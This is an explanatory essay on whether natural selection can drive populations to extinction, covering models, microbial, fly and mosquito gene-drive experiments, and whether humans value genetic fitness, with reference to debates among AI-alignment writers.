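Yudkowsky's other example of direct collapse is a virus that becomes too deadly. Inside a host, the viruses that copy themselves fastest soon outnumber the rest. But if the host dies before infecting anyone else, they all die with it. Selection within hosts therefore favours fast copying, even when selection between hosts favours somewhat slower copying. Yudkowsky calls this a good real-world case of group selection, which is reasonable if each host's viruses are treated as a group.

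Yudkowsky then speculates that a virus might evolve to the point where selection within hosts overwhelms selection between them, and go extinct as a result. He knows of no disease that has been observed doing this, but writes that it has "probably happened any number of times". A deadly strain can easily run out of hosts in one town and die out there. To take the whole virus with it, the strain would first have to displace the milder ones everywhere. As with the mice, dividing the population into separate groups makes that harder.

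### Losing a safeguard

The perfect copying of DNA is a subtler case, because the trait helps its carriers at first. Suppose some animals in a sexual species acquire a mechanism that copies their DNA without errors. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the animals' descendants get no new ones. They still get useful mutations that arise in other families, through mating. The mechanism therefore spreads to the whole species, and from then on no new mutations arise. In Yudkowsky's telling, an ice age arrives ten thousand years later and the species cannot adapt.

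The first half of this argument is good reasoning. In a sexual species, genes that raise the mutation rate soon become separated from the useful mutations they cause, and the species' future need for variety gives them no advantage today. The weak point is the word "perfect". A commenter objected that correcting errors takes energy and materials, so selection stops improving accuracy when the remaining mutations do less harm than the extra correction would. That seems right, and it makes the example a thought experiment. The ending also assumes that the species has too few existing alleles to survive an ice age. Mating still combines those alleles in new ways, so a species with enough of them might survive without new mutations.

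The gene for self-sacrifice, which Yudkowsky names after Frodo, is openly imaginary, but the arithmetic is correct. If 100 animals in 1,000 carry the gene and one carrier dies saving the rest, the carriers' share falls from 10% to 9.9% (99 in 999). After roughly a hundred such disasters the gene is gone, and the next disaster kills the whole population. How fast this happens depends on details that Yudkowsky leaves out. If all the carriers sacrificed themselves together, the gene would vanish at once. In a population of millions, where one death was enough, chance differences in family size would matter far more than the sacrifice. The example also requires the sacrifice to help carriers and non-carriers equally, because a gene that mostly saved its carrier's relatives could spread.

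Yudkowsky's example about humans is the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. His post cites an experiment in which a student appeared to have an epileptic seizure, and gives the rate of help as 85% with one bystander and 31% with five. The second figure is misleading because it is the share of individual participants who acted, not the victim's chance of getting help from somebody. In the original 1968 study, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané placed each participant alone in a room, and some believed that four others were also listening. Of those participants, 31% acted. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would do so about 84% of the time.

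Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evolutionary part of the example is speculation. Selection among hunter-gatherers may have favoured people who helped non-relatives, and then those who were last to step forward. The experiment didn't test this, and people might just as well learn to wait for others. Yudkowsky says that if humanity dies because almost nobody responds to the threats it faces, it will have evolved to extinction. Even if the speculation is right, the threat would be the cause of death, and selection would at most have made people less ready to deal with it.

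A lost safeguard may not count as evolving to extinction at all. In the discussion under the post, a defender of Yudkowsky was willing to set aside every case in which the environment changes for outside reasons, and argued that the driving Y would still be enough to support the argument. That concession is sensible, because a species that dies in an ice age has died partly of the ice age, and almost any extinct species lacked some trait that would have saved it. Lost safeguards are still worth knowing about, because a population can lose them while it is doing well. Error-free animals, for example, would be healthier than their ancestors until the climate changed.

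### Transposons and cancer

Two of the examples concern selection inside an organism. Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into other places in the genome. An ordinary allele can at most replace its rivals at one place, but a transposon can keep adding copies. Yudkowsky says transposons make up around half of the maize genome. A 300-letter transposon called Alu appears between 300,000 and a million times in human DNA. Others, called P elements, seem to have spread through every population of a fruit fly species within 50 years. The copying causes mutations, and most of those that have any effect are harmful.

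These examples are broadly well established. Presgraves and colleagues describe transposons as the largest single part of many genomes and say most are parasites. But some now perform essential functions for their hosts, so Yudkowsky's remark that they don't help the species is too sweeping. He doesn't claim that they kill species. They are evidence that DNA can spread without benefiting its carriers, which is the less controversial half of the argument.

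Cancer is also a real case of selection, among cells. Cells that keep dividing when they should stop come to outnumber normal cells, eventually kill the body, and die with it. As with the driving Y, the successful variant destroys what it depends on. But only the cells in one body die out. The species continues through other bodies, because cancers almost never spread from one body to another.

Yudkowsky overstates the danger when he writes that if the cells start evolving, "they rapidly evolve to extinction". Friocourt and colleagues describe competition among the cells that give rise to sperm. These cells divide many times and pick up mutations, some of which let the cells carrying them multiply faster than the rest. The animal usually survives this evolution among its cells.

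As Yudkowsky says, bodies have strong defences against runaway cells. A commenter named Rafe Furst found this hopeful, arguing that new levels of organization tend to emerge and restrain the lower-level parts that would destroy them, as bodies restrain cells and cultures restrain ideas. But bodies acquired their defences through selection among bodies. Over an enormous number of generations, animals that kept their cells under control left more offspring. Species don't compete and reproduce in anything like those numbers, so selection has had far less opportunity to give them similar defences.

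## When does selection destroy a population, and has it been observed?

A driving Y chromosome spreads because of what happens to a father's sperm, so it can destroy a population that has plenty of food and no enemies. Ordinary competition for food can also destroy a population. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection within a viable population, meaning one that would have survived if it had not evolved, drives that population to extinction.

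### A model of overharvesting

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model a resource, such as a plant, and the consumers that eat it. Let $N$ be the density of the resource, $C$ the density of consumers, and $s$ the intensity with which each consumer harvests. With one type of consumer, the two densities change at the rates

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(\frac{aN}{1+N} - d - \tilde d N\right) - sNC$$

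$$\frac{dC}{dt} = esNC - (m + \tilde m C)\,C$$

In the first equation, $aN/(1+N)$ is the resource's birth rate per head. It rises with density, as it might in plants that need others flowering nearby to attract pollinators. The resource dies at a basic rate $d$, plus an extra rate $\tilde d N$ from crowding, and consumers remove $sNC$. In the second equation, consumers turn what they eat into offspring with efficiency $e$. They die at a basic rate $m$, plus an extra rate $\tilde m C$ because they compete directly with one another.

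Parvinen and Dieckmann use the values $a = 18$, $d = 1$, $\tilde d = 8$, $e = 0.9$, $m = 0.1$ and $\tilde m = 6$. Without consumers, the resource then settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125. The collapse depends on this threshold, below which the resource has too few births to replace its deaths and dies out.

Now suppose a mutant consumer harvests with intensity $s'$. Its invasion fitness is its long-run growth rate while it is rare, in the environment set by the existing population:

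$$r = es'N - m - \tilde m C$$

where $N$ and $C$ are average densities. The existing consumers are neither increasing nor decreasing, so the same expression with $s$ in place of $s'$ equals zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$r = e(s' - s)N$$

This is positive whenever $s'$ is greater than $s$. The mutant faces the same depleted resource as everyone else but keeps all of its extra harvest. If the population harvests at $s = 3$, the resource settles at 0.67. A mutant that harvests 10% harder then grows at a rate of 0.18 per unit of time while the others don't grow. It takes over, and the next mutant to harvest harder has the same kind of advantage.

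Solving the equations for different harvesting intensities shows where this leads.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource (stable equilibrium) | Consumers (stable equilibrium) | Resource (unstable equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.25 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

After a small disturbance, the populations return to the stable equilibrium. The unstable equilibrium is a tipping point, and a disturbance that pushes the populations past it drives both to extinction. As harvesting intensifies, the two equilibria move towards each other, until they meet and vanish at an intensity of about 4.283. Slightly above that intensity, the resource and its consumers can't persist together at any densities, so the resource falls until it can no longer recover, and the consumers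 starve.

Counting the consumers would give little warning of collapse. Heavier harvesting feeds more of them for a while, so they are more numerous just before the collapse than they were at an intensity of 1.

### Why the collapse has to be sudden

In models of this kind, evolutionary suicide can happen only if the transition to extinction is abrupt. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg, who helped prove this, explains that the population dies out from a relatively high density, and that a species that gradually becomes rarer is disappearing for some other reason.

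To see why, suppose a population shrank smoothly to zero as a trait evolved. Near the end, the few remaining individuals would hardly affect their surroundings, so a mutant would find conditions almost the same as in an empty habitat. A mutant that couldn't sustain itself in an empty habitat therefore couldn't spread, and evolution would stop before the population went extinct. But in the overharvesting model, there are still plenty of consumers just before the collapse, and a mutant can gain at their expense.

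Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, credit Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams with the earliest example of evolutionary suicide, in a 1994 model. Hamilton's driving Y chromosome is older, but it spreads by distorting inheritance. In the 1994 model, prey go extinct because they evolve to be more cautious. Prey that spend more time foraging have more young but are more exposed to predators. Predators need time to eat what they catch, so when prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating and each prey animal is fairly safe.

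Suppose foraging is so dangerous that selection favours prey that forage less. The prey become harder to catch, so more predators are hungry and searching, which increases the danger to any animal that does forage. Selection then favours even less foraging. The birth rate falls, the prey become scarcer, and eventually the population crashes.

This requires predators whose numbers don't depend much on the evolving prey. Predators that ate nothing else would become rarer along with the prey, and Matsuda and Abrams found no evolutionary suicide in that case. Vitale and Kisdi add a second prey species that the predators can eat. In some versions of their model, the first species can evolve to extinction only after it has evolved in a way that lets the second one move in.

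### When selection maximizes something

Parvinen and Dieckmann show that the lack of a quantity for selection to maximize doesn't fully explain these collapses. If consumers don't compete directly, $\tilde m$ is zero and a mutant's invasion fitness is $es'N - m$. Selection then consistently maximizes harvesting intensity, and the average density of the resource falls to $m/(es)$. The consumer that can live on the least food wins, which should make it hard to drive extinct.

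An earlier proof had shown that two equilibria cannot collide in such a model, but the populations can start to fluctuate. With the other values unchanged, this happens at a harvesting intensity of about 0.222. Consumers multiply, eat down the resource and starve, and then the resource recovers. Slightly heavier harvesting makes the swings larger. At about 0.224, the consumer that makes the best use of its food eats the resource down too far for it to recover, and everything dies.

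Another model in the same paper goes further. The population's density in the next generation is

$$x_{t+1} = s x_t^2 e^{-kx_t}$$

where $s$ is now a growth rate and $k$ measures the effect of crowding. The square is there because animals at low density have trouble finding mates. A type with a growth rate of 12 leaves 20% more offspring than a type with a growth rate of 10, however crowded the habitat is and whatever the mix of types. Fitness comparisons therefore never depend on the neighbours, unlike those between the cooperators and defectors described earlier, and selection always raises the growth rate.

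With $k = 1$, the population eventually swings chaotically between high and low densities, and it dies out when $s$ passes about 19.63. At that value, the largest possible boom takes the density to about 10.6, and the crash in the next generation takes it to about 0.054, the density below which too few animals find mates to replace themselves. Any further increase in the growth rate makes the boom bigger and the crash after it fatal. The population does not decline slowly before this kind of extinction, though growing fluctuations might give warning of it.

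*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* reports that models that follow evolution through small mutations commonly produce evolutionary suicide, but the result can depend on which trait evolves. In *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, Parvinen (2016) derived a similar model from the behaviour of individual animals. Selection for better egg survival could lead to chaos and evolutionary suicide, while selection for heavier harvesting only shrank the population until it died out by chance. At the population level, both traits had looked like a single "growth rate". The models show that extinction by selection doesn't need strange genetics, but they cannot show how often it happens.

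### Cheating microbes

Experiments came later. In *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, López-Sepulcre and Rankin (2005) described evolutionary suicide as untested, although they thought three recent studies suggested that it could occur.

One early experiment used *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into spores, which can survive until food returns, and many of the others die. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal bacteria.

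In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted without doing much damage, and others died out. In some mixtures, the cheaters' success made the whole population collapse. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reports that cheaters have repeatedly increased rapidly in laboratory experiments, with large population crashes and even extinctions in some cases.

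Selection causes these collapses. The cheaters become more common because they leave more spores than their rivals, and their spread reduces the number of spores the population can make. But the experimenters supplied the cheaters. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* describes one that had picked up 14 mutations while evolving in a nutrient-rich liquid. So these experiments are better evidence about what happens once cheaters are present than about how often they appear in soil.

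A crash doesn't always lead to extinction, either. After that cheater caused one, a descendant that its discoverers named "phoenix" regained the ability to make spores through a single further mutation.

Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, also saw some mixtures die out entirely when they paired nine natural strains of *Myxococcus*. In most pairs, the strains harmed each other. This is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide because the experiment brought together strains from distant places, and no allele had to spread through a population to cause the damage.

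Cheaters can also make a population fragile without shrinking it. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* reports an experiment that followed hundreds of yeast populations for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough cooperators settled into a stable mix of cooperators and cheaters. The cheaters had no significant effect on the usual population density, but they made the population less resilient and less able to adapt when conditions deteriorated rapidly. The small populations collapsed even though cooperators were becoming more common in them. Selection favored cooperators too slowly to save these populations, so a population that collapses while evolving has not necessarily collapsed because of evolution.

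### Flies without males

The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a natural segregation distorter called SR on its X chromosome. SR kills the sperm that carry a Y, so a male with SR has only daughters, and all of them inherit it. If SR becomes common enough, the population runs out of males.

In *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010), Tom Price, Gregory Hurst and Nina Wedell tested whether polyandry, in which a female mates with more than one male, could prevent this. They let females in some laboratory populations mate with several males and restricted females in others to one. According to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*, five of the twelve single-mating populations died out within 15 generations, one of them within nine, because they had no males left. None of the multiple-mating populations died out, and SR was much rarer in them.

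This is because males with SR make only about half as many sperm as normal males. That hardly matters when a female mates once, but when sperm from several males compete, the normal males father most of the young. The single-mating populations are good evidence of selection causing extinction, because the spread of SR produced the shortage of males. However, the conditions may need to be quite artificial, since wild females of this species generally mate with several males.

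### Mosquitoes with a gene drive

The clearest demonstration so far that selection can destroy a population uses a gene drive designed to do so. A gene drive is a segregation distorter, either natural or engineered. Researchers hope to use one against *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria.

In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (2018), Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues inserted a drive into *doublesex*, a gene involved in sexual development. The drive encodes a molecular tool that, in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, cuts the ordinary copy of the gene on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, so the drive ends up on both. Males with one copy of the drive therefore passed it to about 96% of their offspring, and females to more than 99%.

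Males with two copies of the drive are fertile, but females with two copies develop partly male features, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Females with one copy had about half as many offspring as normal. The drive spreads even though it harms the females that carry it and is disastrous for the population once most females inherit two copies.

Kyrou and colleagues set up two cages of mosquitoes, each with 300 normal females, 150 normal males and 150 males carrying one copy of the drive, so the drive started at 12.5% of the copies of the gene. They chose 650 eggs at random to start each new generation. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share of carriers stalled at 65–70% for several generations before reaching 100% in generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs.

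The gene drive seems to be the only plausible cause of these extinctions. The researchers tracked the drive as it spread, they knew how it sterilized females, and their model had predicted that it would take over in 9 to 13 generations, with some variation due to chance. Two small cages are very different from a continent of wild mosquitoes, but *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reports a later test in large indoor cages, with mosquitoes of different ages and more natural feeding and mating. The drive eliminated these populations too, within a year.

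People started the process, but the drive then spread through its own inheritance, without anyone choosing carriers in each generation. Some newer designs depend more on human help. Strampelli, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *A male-drive female-sterile system*, built a drive that sterilizes every female carrying at least one copy, while males stay fertile and pass it on. It can eliminate caged populations after repeated releases. Its designers meant it to be self-limiting, so it is a promising method of pest control but weaker evidence that a harmful gene can destroy a population unaided.

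### Bacteria that poison themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1% glucose. The bacteria turned the glucose into acids, which lowered the liquid's pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells. When they added enough of a buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the bacteria lived.

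Less sugar could save the population, because it supported fewer bacteria, which made less acid. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, which all slow bacterial growth, could also save it. At one intermediate level of buffer, a dense starting population died while a sparse one survived.

Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 strains of soil bacteria for their effect on acidity. They further tested the 21 strains that changed it most, and five of these died at the low buffer level but grew at the high one. Self-poisoning was therefore fairly common among strong acid and alkali producers in these conditions, though not among soil bacteria in general.

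None of this shows that selection was responsible. A population of identical cells would have died the same way, and the experiment did not track the spread of any variant. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that fast glucose use helps an individual bacterium but harms the population, so the trait could be a product of evolutionary suicide. To test this, researchers would need to grow fast and slow acid producers together and see whether the fast ones take over and kill a population that the slow ones would have kept alive.

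However, selection does not always favour self-poisoning, and at least some bacteria have evolved protection against it. In several species of *Burkholderia*, the cells sense how crowded they are and change their metabolism before they poison themselves. Mutants that have lost this sense die.

### Why collapse isn't seen more often

A gene can destroy a caged population in eight generations, but wild populations survive such genes partly because other genes in the genome evolve to suppress them. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes a distorter called *Paris* on the X chromosome of another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*. Over about two decades it spread from southeast Africa to the Indian Ocean islands and north to Egypt, leaving strongly female-biased populations wherever it became common. Within a few years, suppressor genes followed on the Y chromosome and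 on chromosomes that both sexes share, and restored the balance of males and females. *Paris* is still spreading, and the suppressors are spreading behind it.

A natural population is in danger if a suppressor evolves too late, but engineers of gene drives worry that resistance will evolve too soon. An earlier drive against a different fertility gene in *Anopheles gambiae* began to spread, but mutations that the drive could not cut were already detectable in the second generation, and they stopped it completely. Kyrou and colleagues chose their target in *doublesex* because it hardly varies among related mosquitoes, which suggests that most mutations there ruin the gene. They found a few mutations at the site and none that left the female version of the gene working, but they don't claim that resistance is impossible.

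A more damaging gene drive selects more strongly for resistance. *Gene drive escape from resistance depends on mechanism and ecology* finds in its models that a fairly mild drive can avoid strong selection for resistance, but that it causes extinction only if the species already has a low birth rate.

SR in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is a puzzling exception. Nobody has found a suppressor, although biologists have studied the chromosome since the 1930s and its distinctive arrangement is more than a million years old. Males with SR have no fertile sons, yet SR has neither taken over nor disappeared. It makes up at most about 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer towards the north, and is absent in Canada. This pattern has hardly changed in about 80 years, or perhaps 500 generations.

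Multiple mating seems to be part of the reason. In *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014) compared wild populations and found that females mate with more males in the north, where SR is rare. But a later model suggests that multiple mating alone would not hold SR at a steady frequency. Females with two copies of SR also have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. As SR becomes more common, more females have two copies and its advantage shrinks. Together the two effects might keep SR's frequency steady, although Price and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why northern females mate more often, or why SR has stayed stable for so long.

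House mice offer stronger evidence from outside the laboratory. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* describes a population in which 11.8% of 3,126 newborns carried the t-haplotype, the distorter that Yudkowsky apparently had in mind. A model predicts that 66% would have carried it if each female had mated with only one male. When a carrier's sperm compete with a normal male's, the carrier fathers only about 11% of the young. The model predicts that the t-haplotype will disappear if more than 58% of females mate with several males, and the estimate for this population was about 61%. The estimate is close enough to the threshold that the prediction could easily be wrong, but the t-haplotype has been declining there since 2002.

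### Separation, policing and costs

Dividing a population into groups can keep relatives together, stop a collapse from spreading, and help the population recover from one. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes a simulation with 30 groups of microbes that depend on a substance only cooperators make. Cheaters invade and the total population collapses. As numbers fall, the groups become more different from one another by chance, and some end up with only cooperators. Those groups grow and the population recovers, which could not happen this way in a single well-mixed population.

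Some organisms also evolve ways to police cheaters. In an experiment reported by Infection Control Today, Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer let normal *Myxococcus* evolve alongside a cheater for 20 rounds of starvation. The normal bacteria evolved to suppress the cheater and benefited directly from doing so. But the experimenters removed the cheaters after every round and added the same unevolved strain at the start of the next. This gave the normal bacteria time to adapt and kept the cheaters from evolving in response. In a wild population, the cheaters might take over first or evolve resistance to the policing.

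*The Limits of Our Explanation* describes policing in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Cooperative cells release cyanide, which harms cheaters that cannot make the enzyme that breaks it down. As with suppressor genes, this policing evolves because it benefits the cells that do it.

The simplest protection is that most traits have drawbacks for the individuals that carry them. In the overharvesting model, extra harvesting has no drawback for the consumer, so selection never stops increasing it. Suppose instead that harvesting at intensity $s$ adds $0.1s^2$ to a consumer's death rate, perhaps because it spends more time exposed to predators. With the other values as in the table, harvesting intensity then stops evolving at about 3.5, the resource stays at about 0.78, and both species survive. A drawback can protect the population incidentally, but only if it grows fast enough to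 cancel the trait's benefit before the population reaches the point of extinction.

### The missing evidence from the wild

Collapse may also be more common than it looks. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that an enormous number of species have died out, some perhaps through evolutionary suicide. Species that destroy themselves quickly leave nothing to study, so the species alive today are a biased sample. Their survival therefore doesn't prove that selection protects species, though this bias isn't evidence that selection killed the others.

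Getting that evidence would be difficult even for a population that is dying out now. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* lists the obstacles to showing that evolution has saved a wild population, and much the same ones apply to showing that it has destroyed one. Extinction depends partly on chance, so a convincing study needs many similar populations. Researchers have to follow them for many generations, show that a genetic change altered their numbers, and rule out the effects of weather, food supply and everything else they cannot control. Keeping the insects in cages avoided most of these problems in the fly and mosquito experiments. For a species that vanished long ago, fossils may show when its numbers fell, but they rarely show which alleles were spreading at the time.

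## Do humans value what they were selected for?

Many people have understood natural selection since Darwin published his theory in 1859, but hardly any have responded by trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Evolutionary psychologists have a good explanation for this. Writers on AI still disagree about whether this behavior makes humans one of selection's failures or its greatest success.

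### Adaptations and goals

An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it helped the ancestors who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides criticized colleagues who explained people's current behavior by its current benefits to their fitness. Present benefits cannot have shaped a trait that people were already born with. An adaptation that still helps does so because today's conditions resemble those in which it evolved.

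Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in each other. They attribute this to an adaptation against incest, which dampens attraction between people who spent their first years together. Among our ancestors, those people were usually siblings, but on the kibbutz the same adaptation ruled out suitable partners. The adaptation explains the behaviour whether or not it benefits anyone now, though a biologist who insisted on a present benefit could always invent one, such as that strangers are easier to deceive.

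Tooby and Cosmides think the mistake arises partly because biologists talk loosely about the "goal" of evolution and then slip into attributing that goal to the organism. People salt their eggs because they like salt, so it makes little sense to ask how the salt will increase their fitness. It is more useful to ask how a taste for salt helped people who had trouble getting any.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), titled after a line by Tooby and Cosmides, uses taste buds to distinguish an adaptation's cause, its physical form and its consequences today, which are easy to confuse. People have a taste for sugar because their ancestors who liked sugar ate better and had more children. The taste physically consists of a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuitry. Today it may lead to overeating, poor health and fewer children. Only the sensor and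 the circuitry are inside the person, and they contain no record that sugar was once worth seeking because calories were scarce.

### Hunger, lust, love and status

Reproduction itself is a poor signal for an animal to learn from, because it comes so long after the behaviour that made it possible. An ancestor who ate fatty food in autumn might survive the winter and have a child the next summer, but no simple brain could connect the two. Selection therefore favoured brains that rewarded proxies closer at hand. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky adds that when our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get these same rewards. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that planned directly for genetic fitness is possible in principle. But building one would have meant redesigning the whole system, whereas attaching a planner to the existing rewards took much less. (How much a genome can specify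 about a goal is a further question.)

Hunger is the simplest case. Sweetness was a reliable sign of calories until people learned to refine sugar and add it to many foods. Artificial sweeteners such as sucralose now provide the taste with almost no calories. A proxy can stop tracking what it used to track without reducing fitness. For someone who already eats too much, the sweetener is probably a better choice than sugar.

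Contraception separates the pleasure of sex from reproduction, roughly as sweeteners separate sweetness from calories. The pleasure does not depend on whether conception is possible, and for most of human history it hardly needed to, because reliable contraception is recent. People did try to prevent pregnancy earlier, and devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

Sex alone was never enough to pass on a person's genes, because a human baby needs years of care. Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, points to anthropologists' accounts of foraging societies in which parents let unwanted infants die of neglect. Selection therefore also had to favour parents who wanted to keep their children alive. Yet people can love an adopted child as much as any other. When nearly every child a person raised was a relative, there was little selection pressure to love only genetic relatives.

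Status is a less obvious proxy, but it may matter more for the number of children people have today. In many small-scale societies, people with more wealth and status also had more children, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*. So ancestors who strove for status often passed on more of their genes. In societies with modern markets, researchers often find no relationship, or find that people with more wealth and status have fewer children.

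### Fewer children in richer societies

The fall in fertility is the largest piece of evidence in the dispute. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes how mothers went from typically having more than five children to fewer than three. In most of Europe, this decline began in the second half of the nineteenth century, while living standards were rising. Biologists find the decline puzzling because animals usually have more young when they have more resources.

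Better contraception made it easier to have smaller families, but it doesn't explain why people wanted them. Birth rates were falling for decades before the contraceptive pill became available in 1960. People managed to have smaller families by other means, which suggests that many of them already wanted to.

Low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. According to United Nations figures in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people...* (2026), 131 of 237 countries and areas have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly what a population needs to replace itself without migration. About 68% of the world's people live in them. In a paper from August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world average has dropped to about 2.2 or lower. That is probably already below the world's replacement rate, which is higher than that of rich countries because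 more children die young. They believe world fertility has never fallen below replacement before, even during wars and pandemics. Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports that their model projects the world's population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations expected about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Wealth does not always lead people to have fewer children. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* finds that among Japanese men born in 1971–1975, those with higher incomes were more likely to have children, and more likely to have at least three. Among women, those with regular jobs were the least likely to have any children, or at least three. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that very rich countries may end up with the highest birth rates in the world, though still below replacement.

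### Do small families pay off later?

Having fewer children could still increase fitness if it led to more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if those children became rich and raised large families, the parents might end up with more descendants than a couple who had six. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued along these lines.

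The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has a different explanation, based on status. People evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families for the sake of both, because these advantages used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. A modern economy offers almost endless ways to invest in a child's prospects. But nearly all children now survive, and few adults are too poor to have any, so the extra investment raises status without increasing the number of descendants.

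To decide between these explanations, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Swedish registers let them trace almost all of these people's descendants up to 2009. They estimated each person's long-run fitness as

$$\sum_i r_i v_i$$

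where $r_i$ is the relatedness of living descendant $i$ to that person and $v_i$ is the number of further children the descendant could expect to have. Two grandchildren who could each expect 1.6 more children, for instance, would add $2 \times 0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.8$.

Small families did bring social advantages. People who grew up in families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of these advantages lasted for generations, and they were greatest in families that already had high status.

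The advantages did not lead to more descendants. People in the study who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and higher estimated fitness. The relationship was nearly linear, even for the largest families, and the correlation between number of children and long-run fitness was 0.84. On average, people had 1.7 children, far fewer than would have maximized their fitness.

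These results are strong evidence, at least for Sweden, against the idea that small families increase genetic fitness in the long run. They fit Kaplan's explanation but do not show that striving for status made people limit their families. The study covers one generation from one part of a country with an unusually generous welfare state, and it has no genetic data. It is also observational, so people who had eight children may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, only a very large hidden difference would make two children the best number for fitness.

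Conditions were harsher in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church registers to study Finnish families of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In landless families, each additional birth added less to a mother's fitness, because fewer of the children survived to reproduce. Landowning families showed no such decline. An inclination to limit births when resources are short could therefore have been useful to some of our ancestors, even though it leaves a modern Swede with fewer descendants.

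*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares Kaplan's theory with several others, including the theory that human psychology has not adapted to modern contraception. Under both theories, low fertility is a maladaptation, but they differ on which proxy has failed.

### Has selection failed or succeeded?

No one in the dispute claims that humans spend their lives calculating how to spread their genes. They disagree about whether not doing so counts as a failure, and their answers depend on what they think humans were selected for.

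Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that people regularly give up genetic fitness for other things they value, and illustrates this with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe, fertile places more efficiently, without making you less attractive to potential partners. In another, the offer is to die now and have your atoms rearranged into something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. A being that cared only about its genetic fitness would find the second offer almost irresistible, but most people would find it horrifying.

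Soares agrees that people care deeply about their children, but doubts that they care about their children's genomes. He asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value about their children had been lost if the children moved their minds into silicon. Thought experiments are weak evidence about what people would do, but this one is convincing mainly because it fits ordinary behaviour, such as choosing to have two children when one could afford five.

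Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell judges success by the number of copies, and humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. By that measure, what individuals think about while achieving this is irrelevant. In many species most individuals never reproduce, and selection works by trying many variants and keeping the few that succeed. Cannell also thinks a brain running on 20 watts does better by pursuing a complicated set of proxies than by trying to work out the genetic consequences of everything.

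Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to make a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out this way, perhaps built by dinosaurs or elephants, but there are none. Their absence is weak evidence, because no other species seems to have come close to building a civilization and because, as Cannell acknowledges, humans could not have observed their own extinction.

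Population size is also a strange measure of success. One reader of Cannell's post suggested using total body mass, which is greater for cattle than for humans because humans breed cattle for food. A more basic problem is that selection does not favour large populations as such.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised this objection in his debate with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, so the right test is whether people maximize the relative frequency of their own genes, given the opportunities they have. They plainly don't, since few men are interested in donating sperm, even though a healthy man could father a great many children that way. Couples who could easily raise another child use contraception. Benson-Tilsen also finds the idea of a world populated entirely by copies of himself repellent, though by this test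 it ought to be the best outcome imaginable.

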